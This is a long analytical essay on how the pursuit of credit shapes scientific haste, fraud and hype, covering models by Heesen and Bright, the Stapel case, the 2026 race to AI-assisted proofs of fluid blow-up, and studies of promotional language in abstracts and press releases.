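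Penalties for flawed papers are probably too small to deter haste in most fields, because so few errors come to light. If others exposed one flawed paper in ten and the rest earned full credit, the author would have to lose nine papers' worth of credit for each exposure to make flawed papers worth nothing on average. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, a penalty a hundred times the reward for a new finding did not stop the decline in effort. The *Report on reproducibility in condensed matter physics* (2025) warns that the rewards of a high-profile paper might sometimes outweigh the penalties for sloppy or even fraudulent work, at every stage of a career. It adds that a result can be more valuable to its authors when other groups find it hard to replicate, which gives them a reason not to make checking easy. Concern for reputation should deter careless work best where other scientists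 quickly build on a result and notice when it fails.

Another objection is that speed is good for society. Patients benefit from getting a treatment a year earlier, and other researchers can build on a finding only after they hear about it. Heesen agrees that some speed is valuable, which is why the best level of reliability in his model is below 1. The objection refutes his argument only if society gains more from early, flawed papers than their authors do. That could happen in a young field, where a wrong answer may draw attention to a good question. The priority rule may also lead to earlier discoveries. Heesen thinks people are misled by errors more often than they learn from them, but he supports this with examples rather than measurements, and the balance surely varies between fields.

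Readers can also protect themselves by discounting new results. If they know that only a third of the results in a field replicate, they can treat each new one as a lead worth following up, so a false finding does less damage. But discounting doesn't bring back the good findings that were lost to haste. It can even make the incentives worse, because readers who can't tell careful papers from rushed ones will discount both equally. If every paper earned the same credit, the scientist in the worked example would do best to publish as fast as possible, regardless of whether the results were true. Discounting improves incentives when readers can see signs of care, such as a large sample, and reward them. Heesen also argues that abolishing peer review would not solve the problem, since scientists would still have to decide what to read and cite before anyone knew which results would last.

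Scientists care about things besides credit. Heesen admits that pride in good work, or irrationality, might offset the incentive to hurry, though he thinks it would be a surprising coincidence if they cancelled it exactly. He adds that if credit decides who succeeds in science, scientists who rush will tend to outcompete those who don't.

### Racing without the risk of error

If hurry could do harm only by causing errors, scientists who could check their results easily and reliably would have little to fear from a race. Mathematicians are now close to that position. They can write a proof in the programming language Lean and have a computer check it step by step. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement does not quite match what they meant. In Heesen's terms, α is close to zero, so credit should no longer push mathematicians to work too fast.

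A race in September 2026 suggests otherwise. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, announced that they had used AI models to help prove that the Euler equations can "blow up", meaning that they predict infinite speeds. These equations describe idealised fluids without friction. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced 12 hours later that its AI had proved that the more realistic Navier–Stokes equations can blow up too, which solved one of the seven Millennium Problems, each worth a million-dollar prize.

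According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company began work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that it later connected with Alpöge and Buckmaster. Its AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and checking it in Lean took another 17. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. Sebastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied that their work had influenced the company's proof.

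Haste affected the explanation but not the correctness of the mathematics, since both teams' proofs passed the Lean check. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster described the AI models' English version of his and Alpöge's proof as barely readable, and the pair had started rewriting it step by step so that others could follow it. Buckmaster said that outside pressure led them to publish before the papers were in good shape. This closely resembles the race that Bobtcheff and colleagues describe, in which researchers who already have a breakthrough spend less time improving it because a rival may publish first.

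A few days later, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). They called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and said that AI companies were harming mathematics by pushing to solve famous problems as a benchmark. They complained that rushed announcements leave no time to write up a proof properly, isolate its new ideas or cite the earlier work it depends on. They did not claim that the proofs are wrong.

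Heesen's argument can accommodate this complaint with a small change, which is to replace the flawed results in his model with correct proofs that nobody has explained. Such proofs take less time to produce and earn most of the credit, but they are less useful to other mathematicians. Machine checking ensures that the theorems are true, but it doesn't remove the incentive to hurry at the expense of explanation.

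How much this matters depends on what an unexplained proof is worth, and mathematicians disagree about that. Timothy Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees with much of the declaration but says that many mathematicians, himself included, are driven mainly by wanting to solve problems. He does not want to tell them their attitude is wrong. If a solution has value in itself, less is lost when the explanation is poor. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind goes further in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He points out that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they have not fully digested, and he sees machine-checked proofs as additions to their toolkit. Someone can also explain a proof after it is published, in which case a race only delays understanding.

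Other critics blame mathematicians' own rewards. The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, finds it odd to offer a million dollars for a solution and then insist that the journey was what mattered. M. Levent Doğan, the other contributor to Proofs and Prompts, observes that departments count papers and judge young researchers by their publication lists, so they have little reason to blame machines for getting good at producing what they reward. This fits the argument that credit encourages hurry, but the episode is weak evidence about ordinary scientists. As Howlett explains in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, AI companies solve famous problems to show off their models. Publicity may have mattered more to them than mathematicians' respect.

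Grant Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate the rest of it*, proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", which show how someone could have thought of an idea. Mathematicians already value this work but reward it less than new proofs. Sanderson quotes Gowers on editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a guide to the field, which took roughly half his working time for about five years. Gowers said he probably would not have been offered the job without his Fields Medal. Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics for a living, acknowledges that the proposal could look self-serving. He also concedes that no computer program will ever check explanations as Lean checks proofs. Mathematicians would have to judge explanations early and would make mistakes, as reviewers of papers in other sciences do, so authors competing for this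 credit could again gain by hurrying.

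## Fraud by scientists who seek credit and by scientists who seek truth

Heesen's hurried scientist publishes too early but reports its findings honestly. A common explanation of fraud extends the same reasoning to scientists who are willing to make up results. The journalists William Broad and Nicholas Wade wrote in 1983 that for many scientists the wish to establish credit intrudes on the search for truth. If so, an obvious remedy is to make scientists care less about credit and more about truth. In *On Fraud* (2016), the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright argues that this remedy could increase fraud.

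### Whether fraud pays

*Fraud in Science: An Economic Approach* treats fraud as a deliberate gamble under uncertainty. In the simplest version, a faked result brings its author a gain G, over and above what honest work would have earned, if nobody detects it. If somebody does, the author loses L. With a chance d of detection, faking pays on average when (1 − d) × G is greater than d × L, or in other words when

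d < G / (G + L)

If a scientist would lose twenty times as much from being caught as they would gain from a faked paper, they can expect to benefit from faking only when the chance of detection is below 1 in 21 (just under 5%).

G and L both depend on career stage. A researcher whose contract is about to end, and who must leave science without another good paper, could gain a career by faking one and has little to lose. If the gain and the loss are equal, the expected gain from faking exceeds the expected loss whenever the risk of being caught is below 50%. A professor with a permanent post would gain little from one more paper and would lose a salary and a reputation if exposed. On this calculation, established scientists should be the least tempted.

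Heesen (2024) argues in *Cumulative Advantage and the Incentive to Commit Fraud in Science* that looking at one paper at a time understates the incentive to commit fraud, because credit for one paper helps a scientist earn credit for later ones. A successful early paper helps its author win a grant, a better post and graduate students, which all help to produce more papers. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage. In Heesen's model, each paper earns credit at a steady rate until somebody exposes it as wrong or dishonest. The more credit an academic's papers are earning, the faster their rate of publication climbs, though with diminishing returns. The model runs for five years, roughly the length of a doctorate or the wait for a decision on tenure (a permanent post).

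Heesen compares an honest strategy with a dishonest one. An honest paper earns one unit of credit a year until others expose it, which happens at a rate of 1/6 per year, and then it earns nothing. A dishonest paper earns 1.25 units a year, but others expose it at a rate of 1/4 per year, and from then on its author loses half a unit a year. "Dishonest" covers everything from fabrication to spreading one study over several papers, since Heesen thinks the same incentives apply to all.

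| Outcome after five years | Honest | Dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Average credit from one paper published at the start | 3.39 | 2.49 |
| Average credit from all papers | 21.52 | 21.28 |
| Chance of earning at least 30 units | 24.2% | 26.6% |
| Chance of earning at least 50 units | 2.1% | 3.5% |

A single dishonest paper earns about a quarter less credit than an honest one. Over all papers the difference almost disappears, because dishonest papers bring in more credit at first and do their damage only after the academic has turned that credit into resources and further papers. In *The Scientific Ponzi Scheme*, Zollman (2019) had already used a simpler model to argue that this cycle makes fraud more appealing and very hard to combat. In a Ponzi scheme, a swindler pays earlier investors with the money of later ones.

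The last two rows of the table matter most for young scientists. A candidate who narrowly misses the standard for a job gets no more than one who misses it by a lot, so it can be rational to maximise the chance of reaching the standard instead of average credit. Dishonest work makes the credit a scientist earns more variable. When few candidates succeed, it can therefore offer a better chance of success even if it earns slightly less credit on average. Heesen also tried adding an earlier hurdle, such as getting a first job, halfway through the five years. When dishonest papers earned only 10% more credit than honest ones, the extra hurdle raised the share of parameter settings in which dishonesty gave the better chance of reaching 30 units from 9% to 19%.

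The risk of fraud is therefore highest in the years before a job or tenure decision. Credit gained dishonestly early in that period has time to grow, and other researchers have little time to find problems in papers published late in it. By Heesen's formula, with the numbers above, a dishonest paper published in the last 2.3 years before the decision brings more credit than an honest one, even on its own.

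Heesen calls these numbers fairly arbitrary, and the results depend heavily on how much extra credit dishonesty brings. When he varied the other parameters, dishonest academics earned more credit on average than honest ones in 17% of settings if their papers earned 10% more credit, and in 99% if their papers earned 60% more. He infers that most fields contain at least some people who benefit from dishonesty, since some academics are better than others at making shoddy work look good. The model probably describes questionable research practices better than fabrication. It assumes that others expose an author's papers one at a time, but someone who discovers one invented dataset has good reason to check the author's other papers.

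In the simulations, the most successful academic was dishonest and earned 458 units of credit, compared with 302 for the most successful honest one. Heesen worries that real science may also reward people who gambled on fraud and got away with it. He cites a review of exposed frauds, mostly in psychology and biomedicine, in which the culprits were typically either highly respected scientists or junior scientists who published with respected colleagues. But he warns that such samples are probably biased, and famous scientists' work presumably attracts more scrutiny.

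### Why a truth-seeker might lie

Now suppose a scientist only wants her field to believe the truth. She is 95% sure that a hypothesis is true, but her own experiment produces data that are five times as likely if it is false as if it is true. Her odds fall from 19 to 1 to 3.8 to 1, so she is still about 79% sure. Her colleagues started at 50%, and an honest report would lower their confidence to about 17%. If she faked an equally strong result in favour of the hypothesis, their confidence would rise to about 83%.

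Suppose the field accepts whatever it considers more likely. By her estimate, an honest report leaves the field with a 21% chance of being right, and a fake one with 79%. She has a reason to tell what Bright calls a noble lie because she cares about what her colleagues believe.

In Bright's model, a group of scientists investigates a question with a fixed set of possible answers, one of which is true. Each scientist privately gets a result that points to one of the answers, not necessarily the true one. The result makes that answer seem more likely, but the scientist may still doubt it. Everyone then announces an answer, and the community adopts one of them by a kind of vote. Bright's main assumption about the voting rule is that extra support never hurts an answer's chances. A scientist commits fraud by announcing an answer other than the one their own result pointed to.

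Bright's credit-seeker wants the community to adopt the answer they announced, whether or not it is true, while his truth-seeker wants it to adopt the true answer, no matter who announced it. A scientist with mixed motives gains only if the community adopts the answer they announced and that answer is true.

The table applies this to three scientists who decide a yes-or-no question by majority. It shows the best choice for one of them, whose own result is yes, if she is certain of the truth and of what the other two will announce.

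| What the other two announce | What she believes is true | Credit-seeker | Truth-seeker | Mixed motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes | Yes | Honest | Indifferent | Honest |
| Both yes | No | Honest | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| One yes, one no | Yes | Indifferent | Honest | Honest |
| One yes, one no | No | Indifferent | Lies | Lies |
| Both no | Yes | Lies | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Both no | No | Lies | Indifferent | Lies |

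The credit-seeker lies to join a majority that has already formed, while the truth-seeker lies when her vote decides the matter and she distrusts her own result. If fraud carries even a slight risk of punishment, anyone who is indifferent between lying and honesty will report honestly. The fourth row is then the case where the credit-seeker is more honest. The truth-seeker lies there despite the risk, for the good of the field, but the credit-seeker can be on the winning side whichever answer she announces, so she has no reason to risk lying.

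A scientist with mixed motives, who seeks both credit and truth, has all of the truth-seeker's reasons to lie, plus a reason to join a majority that she thinks is right. Bright proves that this holds in general, and he names the theorem after the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who argued in 1898 that science's only aim should be to discover truth. The theorem is a problem for reformers, because few of them hope to eliminate ambition. The psychologist Brian Nosek and two colleagues, for example, proposed making the motive of getting it right competitive with the motive of getting it published, which would probably give scientists mixed motives.

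It would not help if scientists cared only about learning the truth for themselves. They would gain nothing from publishing except the esteem they need to keep access to laboratories and grants. Bright argues that they would therefore publish as if they had mixed motives.

He also thinks that truth-seekers' lies do more damage. In the table, the credit-seeker's lie changes nothing because the other two scientists have already settled the matter, whereas the truth-seeker lies only when the lie will change what the field believes. The most influential scientists therefore have the most opportunity for noble lies. But credit-seekers' lies can do harm when several of them lie at once. If all three scientists are credit-seekers and each expects the other two to say no, all three will say no whatever their experiments found.

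Bright's theorems show that a credit-seeker can be more honest than a truth-seeker, but not that credit-seekers usually are. They compare the situations in which each type would lie, but don't show how often those situations arise. Bright's scientists can also publish any answer, and an exciting one earns no more credit than a dull one, so the model leaves out the temptation central to Heesen's model. Bright acknowledges that this omits a possible source of fraud.

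### What known cases reveal about motive

The Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel admitted in 2011 to fabricating or manipulating data for at least 55 publications. In the foreword to his memoir, *Faking Science* (2014), Stapel says he became "impatient, overambitious, reckless". In *How Diederik Stapel Became A Science Fraud*, the blogger Neuroskeptic quotes his account of the first time he faked data. Alone in his office at the University of Groningen, he changed an unexpected 2 into a 4 and a 3 into a 5, undid the changes, then made them again. He wanted to publish in the best journals and speak in the largest room at conferences.

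Stapel also gives a reason that sounds like a truth-seeker's. He had read the literature thoroughly, his first two experiments on the subject had worked, and other researchers were getting good results, so the third experiment seemed to be the anomaly. When he altered the numbers and got the answer he expected, he felt that "the world had become logical again".

Belief in a hypothesis could explain those first changes, but it is a poor explanation for what followed. According to Zwart's *The Catwalk and the Mousetrap* (2017), Stapel invented all the data for a 2011 paper in *Science*, which reported that litter in Utrecht's railway station made travellers more prejudiced. When he visited the station after colleagues accused him, he realised that nobody could have run the experiment as he had described it. A truth-seeker who tells a noble lie is trying to stop a misleading result from deceiving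 others, but Stapel had no result, so credit seems a much better explanation.

But his career does not fit the simple calculation well. He had been a full professor since 2000, and his fraud began in 2003, when his experiments faltered and, by Zwart's account, he published no academic papers. He had already passed the hurdles that make fraud attractive in Heesen's model, and he had a great deal to lose. A low risk of detection may explain why he did it anyway. "Nobody ever checked my work," he wrote, in a passage quoted in *Derailed*, the Association for Psychological Science's review of the Dutch edition.

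The memoir is weak evidence. Stapel blames, among other things, ambition, laziness, loneliness, pressure to publish and an addiction to answers, a list too long to be informative. The review calls the book "transparently self-serving" and notes that its last chapter uses sentences by Raymond Carver and James Joyce without quotation marks, crediting them only in an appendix. Stapel later said that the book "is a novel", though Zwart thinks it mostly matches the facts. Belief in a hypothesis is also a more flattering motive to admit to than a desire for applause.

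Bright's own evidence of noble lies comes from the makers of scientific atlases in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. They observed particular plants or crystals but drew an idealised specimen, because they feared that readers would mistake one specimen's peculiarities for features of the whole kind. This shows that scientists have misreported what they observed to spread true beliefs. But the atlas makers did it openly and with their colleagues' approval, so it was hardly fraud, and we can't infer from it that people with the same motive would alter data in secret.

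Sometimes we can't tell whether fraud occurred. In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that Gregor Mendel's counts of pea plants, on which he based his laws of inheritance, matched the theory too closely to be genuine. Mendel was right about inheritance, so faking those counts would have been close to a perfect noble lie. But counts can also fit too closely if a researcher stops counting when the ratio looks right, or unconsciously sorts doubtful peas into the expected group. Heesen thinks the accusation was probably false.

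More cases might not settle the question. A scientist usually gets credit when the field accepts their claim as true, so someone who believes a hypothesis and wants to be famous for it has both reasons to fake the data. Known frauds are also unlikely to be representative, according to the model in *The Economics of Scientific Misconduct* (Lacetera and Zirulia, 2011). If a scientist fakes data to promote a hypothesis they believe, and the hypothesis is in fact true, the fraud should be especially hard to find, because later studies will tend to confirm the hypothesis and nobody will have much reason to look at the original data.

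### Whether truth-seekers would really lie

Scientists in Bright's model can announce only an answer, whereas real ones can publish an unwelcome result and explain why they doubt it. If the scientist in the example could persuade her colleagues to share her initial 95% confidence, they would still be 79% sure after an honest report, and she would have no need to lie. She is tempted to lie only if she can't persuade them, which should worry her, because reasons that fail to convince other experts may not be very good. The lie makes the field more likely to be right only if she was justified in being more than 83% sure before she saw the data.

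Truth-seekers should also value one another's evidence. Suppose that five laboratories each run an experiment like hers, which points to the right answer five times in six, and the field goes with the majority. If all five report honestly, the field will be right 96.5% of the time. If three or more report support for the hypothesis whatever they find, the field will always accept it. If their initial confidence was justified, the field will then be right 95% of the time, the same as if no one had run the experiments.

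This is a good argument for a general rule of honest reporting, but it doesn't remove the individual's temptation. If the other four laboratories are honest, she can raise the field's accuracy from 96.5% to 97.8% by always reporting support. Her report makes a difference only when the other four split evenly, and then their evidence cancels out and she is again 79% sure. But colleagues who reason the same way will ruin the evidence for everyone, and readers who suspect them of it will stop trusting what they publish. If her initial confidence should have been 50%, her policy would lower the field's accuracy to 92.6%. Bright similarly concludes that even public-spirited truth-seekers are too individualistic if they put their own view of the truth ahead of their duty to report honestly.

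Many scientists may refuse to lie even when they think lying would do good. Bright's credit-seekers and truth-seekers don't have this scruple, though one could interpret the small cost of fraud in his model as guilt. If that cost were large enough, neither type would lie. The scientist in the example would report honestly if honesty mattered more to her than raising the field's chance of being right by 58 percentage points.

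Experiments suggest that many people care about honesty for its own sake. The economist Johannes Abeler and colleagues combined data from 90 experimental studies and found that people lie surprisingly little, mainly because they want to be honest and to be seen as honest. It is less clear that science has a special norm of honesty. For *The Truth-Telling of Truth-Seekers* (2024), Drupp, Khadjavi and Voss asked more than 1,300 scientists to toss a coin four times and paid them €5 for each tail they reported. They could not identify individual liars, but they could compare the total number of reported tails with what chance would produce. Before the tosses, some scientists answered questions about their work, such as where they had last attended a conference, and the others answered similar questions about their private lives.

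In the first experiment, with 437 responses mostly from European and North American marine scientists, fewer people exaggerated after thinking about their work. A larger, worldwide experiment did not replicate this overall. The effect appeared again among North Americans, but was reversed among scientists from southern Europe and East Asia. Drupp and colleagues conclude that relying on honesty norms would be ineffective for science as a whole. But the temptation in these experiments was money, and someone who wouldn't lie for €5 might still lie to save a field from what they consider a serious mistake.

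### Reforms that only weaken credit

Bright's argument shows that we can't assume a scientist who cares more about truth will lie less. A reform that changed only motives would leave influential scientists who distrust their own results with a reason to misreport them. But the argument does not show that making credit less important would increase fraud. If most frauds are attempts to get exciting results into good journals, weaker rewards for such results should reduce fraud. In *Why Do Scientists Lie?* (Bright, 2021), Bright also says that some of the institutions that make science successful encourage fraud.

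In Bright's model, noble lies would disappear if truth-seekers had almost complete confidence in their own results. He does not recommend this, because scientists would then trust their own experiment even when everyone else in the field had found the opposite. He suggests looking into ways to make science less hierarchical, so that fewer people believe they can sway a whole field.

Better detection should reduce fraud whatever the motive, because it makes faking data a worse gamble for a credit-seeker and makes a truth-seeker's lie less likely to succeed. If colleagues caught nine fakes in ten and then believed the real data, lying would let the scientist in the example raise the field's chance of being right from 21% to only 27%, instead of to 79%. Harsher punishment should deter people who fear for their careers, but a truth-seeker who is willing to sacrifice hers will lie anyway if she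 thinks the lie will work.

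## Hype and overclaiming

Scientists can report every measurement honestly and still mislead people about what the measurements show. In 2016 researchers at Stanford published a trial of stem cell therapy in eighteen stroke patients. The trial had no comparison group, and its purpose was to test whether the treatment was safe, not whether it worked. The *Washington Post* ran a headline about researchers "stunned" by an experiment that had helped a stroke patient walk. The lead researcher warned against overselling the results, but also told the newspaper that a 71-year-old wheelchair user was walking again.

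The philosopher Kristen Intemann (2022) uses this case in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* to distinguish hype from fraud. The trial was presumably good enough for its modest purpose, but without a comparison group, nobody could tell whether the stem cells had caused the recovery. The emphasis on safety was also too optimistic, since six of the eighteen patients had serious adverse effects.

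### When exaggeration becomes hype

Unlike fraud, which breaks the rules of research, hype on Intemann's account breaks the rules of communication. Scientists, journalists and universities all hype results, and they can do so without meaning to. They can also do so by leaving things out. Many news stories have described athletes who had platelet-rich plasma injected for their injuries. Most of these stories did not claim that scientific evidence supported the treatment, but they failed to mention that there was none, despite several trials.

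Hype can't simply mean going beyond the evidence, because every general conclusion does that. For Intemann, hype is inappropriately optimistic exaggeration, and deciding what is inappropriate takes two judgements. One is about what the audience needs. Grant reviewers are experts who can check an applicant's promises, but most newspaper readers can't. The other is about how much evidence is enough, which depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose that acting on a claim brings a benefit B if the claim is true and does harm H if it is false. Acting is then worthwhile on average only if the probability that the claim is true is above

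H / (H + B)

If the harm would be four times the benefit, people should be 80% sure before they act. If the benefit would be nine times the harm, 10% is enough.

People can agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether someone exaggerated. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt discovered by accident that BPA, a chemical in many plastics, was damaging the eggs of her mice. She warned the public when there was little evidence of harm to humans, and the plastics industry accused her of alarmism, which Intemann treats as the pessimistic counterpart of hype. But BPA was then common in baby bottles, and anyone who thinks harming infants is much worse than replacing bottles unnecessarily could find the warning reasonable.

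### Why restraint is a disadvantage

Scientists publish far more than their colleagues can read, so most readers see only a paper's title and perhaps its abstract, and few read the methods. A claim therefore gets attention before anyone checks it. In one analysis of psychiatry trials, 30% of abstracts contained claims exaggerated compared with the paper's text.

If a published claim turns out to be wrong, somebody else usually has to show it, and the original author keeps most of the credit. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared the citations of 228 psychology papers after they failed to replicate with what each paper's earlier record would have predicted. Average citations fell from about 24 a year to 21, a drop of 14%, although the decline grew with time.

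Competition for attention can turn hype into a race. Suppose ten papers compete for the same readers, and a hyped paper attracts twice as much attention as a restrained one. If all ten authors show restraint, each gets 10% of the attention. An author who hypes alone gets 18%, and one who stays restrained while the other nine hype gets 5%. Each author therefore does better by hyping, whatever the others do, unless the drawbacks outweigh the extra attention. When all ten hype, each gets 10% again, and readers are worse informed. An author who wants to stand out must then exaggerate even more, which the sociologist Peter Weingart called "discursive overbidding". Making Science Public's *Hype, honesty and trust* (2012) describes a world in which "moderation no longer seems to be an option".

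Hype can also spread from grant applications to papers. In *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* (2023), Millar and colleagues point out that biomedical researchers spend an estimated 20 to 34 days on each application. When they later write up the research, they may find it convenient to reuse the wording that won them the money.

### Promotional wording in grants and papers

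Scientists use more promotional language than they used to. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022) examined the abstracts of 901,717 successful applications to the US National Institutes of Health from 1985 to 2020 and found that 130 promotional adjectives had become more common.

In *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024) found that the odds of funding could be more than 50% higher for the most promotional biomedical grant applications than for the least. A 50% increase in the odds would raise a 20% chance of funding to about 27%.

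Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*, analysed 136,615 abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*. Each additional percentage point of promotional words, about two words in a typical abstract, predicted 14% more citations a year, or 9% after they adjusted for factors such as journal, year and field.

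Neither study shows that the wording caused the success. A scientist with an unprecedented result has good reason to call it unprecedented, and other scientists have good reason to cite it. Stavrova and colleagues nevertheless write that, for an average paper, adding two promotional words "amounts to an additional 33.6 citations" over 16 years. They treat a correlation as a cause and use the unadjusted 14%. The adjusted figure would give about 22 citations.

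They also found that the link between promotional language and citations has weakened over the years, while the link with mentions in online media has strengthened. One possible explanation is that scientists have become used to such language and discount it more than the public does.

Language models seem to have sped up the trend. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) counted promotional words in the abstracts of 17 million papers published from 2000 to 2024. Use of these words rose in all 23 fields, with a marked increase from 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Computer science now uses them most. In the four fields examined more closely, the quarter of papers with the most words typical of AI writing scored about 30% higher for hype than the quarter with the fewest. This comparison may be partly circular, because "groundbreaking" is both promotional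 and one of the words most typical of AI. Still, scientists used language models on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a large biomedical database, according to *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*.

An author who asks a language model to polish an abstract may get hype they didn't ask for. The prospect of credit still gives them a reason to leave it in. If every abstract sounds groundbreaking, though, hype will no longer help anyone stand out.

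Counting words is a crude way to measure hype, and Intemann warned of this problem with similar methods. The list that Cunningham and colleagues used includes "key", "first", "effective" and "significant", so an author who reports "no significant effect" adds to the count. *Hype or not?* (2025), a paper on detecting promotional language automatically, acknowledges that authors could use its findings to add hype on purpose.

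### Exaggeration in press releases

A better method is to compare claims about a study with those in the paper itself. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, did this for 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, and for 668 news stories about the same studies. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: more direct advice to readers than the paper gave, stronger causal claims from correlations, and conclusions about humans from research on animals or cells. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015.

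| Kind of exaggeration | Year of releases | Releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated, when the release did / did not | Releases that got news coverage, exaggerated / not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% / 17% | 59% / 52% |
| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% / 60% | 57% / 45% |
| Causal claims | 2011 | 33% | 81% / 18% | 57% / 50% |
| Causal claims | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% / 16% | 57% / 56% |
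| Claims about humans | 2011 | 36% | 86% / 10% | 50% / 43% |
| Claims about humans | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% / 9% | 44% / 35% |

Much of the exaggeration in science news, for causal claims and claims about humans, was already in the press release, though people often blame journalists for it. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) note in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* that scientists share the responsibility because they approve these releases. The result for exaggerated advice did not replicate. Bratton and colleagues think this was partly because their definition counted a press officer's sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate as exaggeration if the warning was missing from the paper.

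The last column casts some doubt on the idea that restraint is penalised. Neither team found a statistically significant difference in coverage between exaggerated and accurate releases. In the 2011 data, 69% of releases that included caveats about their causal claims got coverage, compared with 51% of those that didn't. Few releases had caveats, though, and the gap could be due to chance. But in all six comparisons the exaggerated releases did better, by between 1 and 12 percentage points, and both samples were too small to rule out a useful advantage. A Dutch study of 129 press releases, which Bratton and colleagues cite, found that exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. The advantage is probably real but smaller than press officers assume, though their belief in it is enough to drive a competition to exaggerate.

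### Citations to findings that failed to replicate

If hype brings credit, we might expect striking but unreliable papers to receive more of it than reliable ones. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy tested this in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021), using 80 papers from three large replication projects that covered psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, papers that had failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that had replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap did not close after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations to the failed papers acknowledged the failure.

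Experts who bet on the results beforehand predicted fairly well which findings would replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy therefore suggest that reviewers and editors accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, although they say their data cannot show this.

In a blog post, Gelman and Ting (2024) object to sorting papers into "replicable" and "nonreplicable" by whether a single replication was statistically significant. The SCORE programme's results support their objection, since its replication rate depended heavily on how the team defined success. When Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used the size of the replicated effect instead of a yes-or-no verdict, the difference between a complete failure and a perfect replication shrank to 85 citations and narrowly missed statistical significance.

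Larger studies have not found the same pattern. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) examined 190 replication attempts in psychology and found that citations did not predict success. *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023) also found no link between citations and replicability, but papers with more media attention were less likely to replicate. Unreliable papers therefore probably don't earn more citations in general, but if reliable papers don't earn more either, citations give scientists little reason to be careful.

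The publicity for Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's study exaggerated its findings. The university's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, turned 153 more citations into "153 times more", and the magazine Horizons reported "up to 300 times more often". The confusing phrase came from the paper, which describes replicable papers as "cited 153 times less", so comparing the press release with the paper would not have revealed the error. It would have revealed another exaggeration, the press release's statement that nonreplicable papers were cited more "because their findings are interesting".

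### A defence of bold conclusions

In *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, Dang and Bright (2021) argue that scientists may properly publish main results that are false and unjustified, and that they don't even believe themselves. Philosophers often hold that people should assert only what is true, or what they have good reason to believe. Dang and Bright reply that successful scientists, such as the physicist William H. Bragg, have broken these rules, and that science could not succeed in the long run if everyone obeyed them.

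The truth-seeking scientist tempted to tell a noble lie shows why they have a point. She still believed a hypothesis after her own experiment had counted against it, so a rule that scientists publish only conclusions they believe would have stopped her from reporting the conclusion her experiment supported. Yet the field in that example was nearly always right when every laboratory announced what its own experiment showed.

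Waiting to publish until a conclusion is secure can also waste effort. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (2020) describes simulations in which scientists mainly replicate findings that attract unusual interest, roughly the top tenth by citations. In the earlier example, tests of 1,000 hypotheses gave 125 positive results. Replicating every positive result before publication would take 125 more studies, while replicating only the most interesting tenth afterwards would take about 13. Many of the unreplicated findings would be false, but few people would rely on them.

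This is a good defence of publishing bold conclusions, but a much weaker defence of hype. Colleagues can test a conclusion that its author doubts as long as they can see how strong the evidence is, and hype obscures this. If hype also determines which findings attract interest, scientists will try to replicate the best-advertised claims instead of the most important ones. Expert readers can protect themselves to some extent, as shown by their successful bets on which findings would replicate. But most people who kept citing the papers that failed to replicate did not mention the failures.

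### When the readers are patients and policymakers

Dang and Bright distinguish claims that scientists make to one another from what they tell the public, and their defence covers only claims made to other scientists. But the public now reads and hears about claims meant for colleagues. Dang and Bright observed in Nautilus during the Covid-19 pandemic that people tend to think highly of published science and expect scientists to be prudent.

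Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, two studies with fewer than forty patients each suggested that the drug hydroxychloroquine might help people with the disease. The studies might have been worth publishing for specialists, who could run larger trials and wait for the results. But patients and ministers often have to decide before a finding has been replicated, and several heads of government, including Donald Trump, promoted the drug. According to Intemann, people with lupus who depended on it then faced a shortage, and some Covid-19 patients refused to join trials of other treatments because they assumed that hydroxychloroquine worked best.

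Critics of hype often add that it destroys public trust in science. Little research has tested this, as Master and Resnik pointed out in *Hype and public trust in science*. Intemann claims only that hype gives people a good reason to distrust scientists, whether or not they do.

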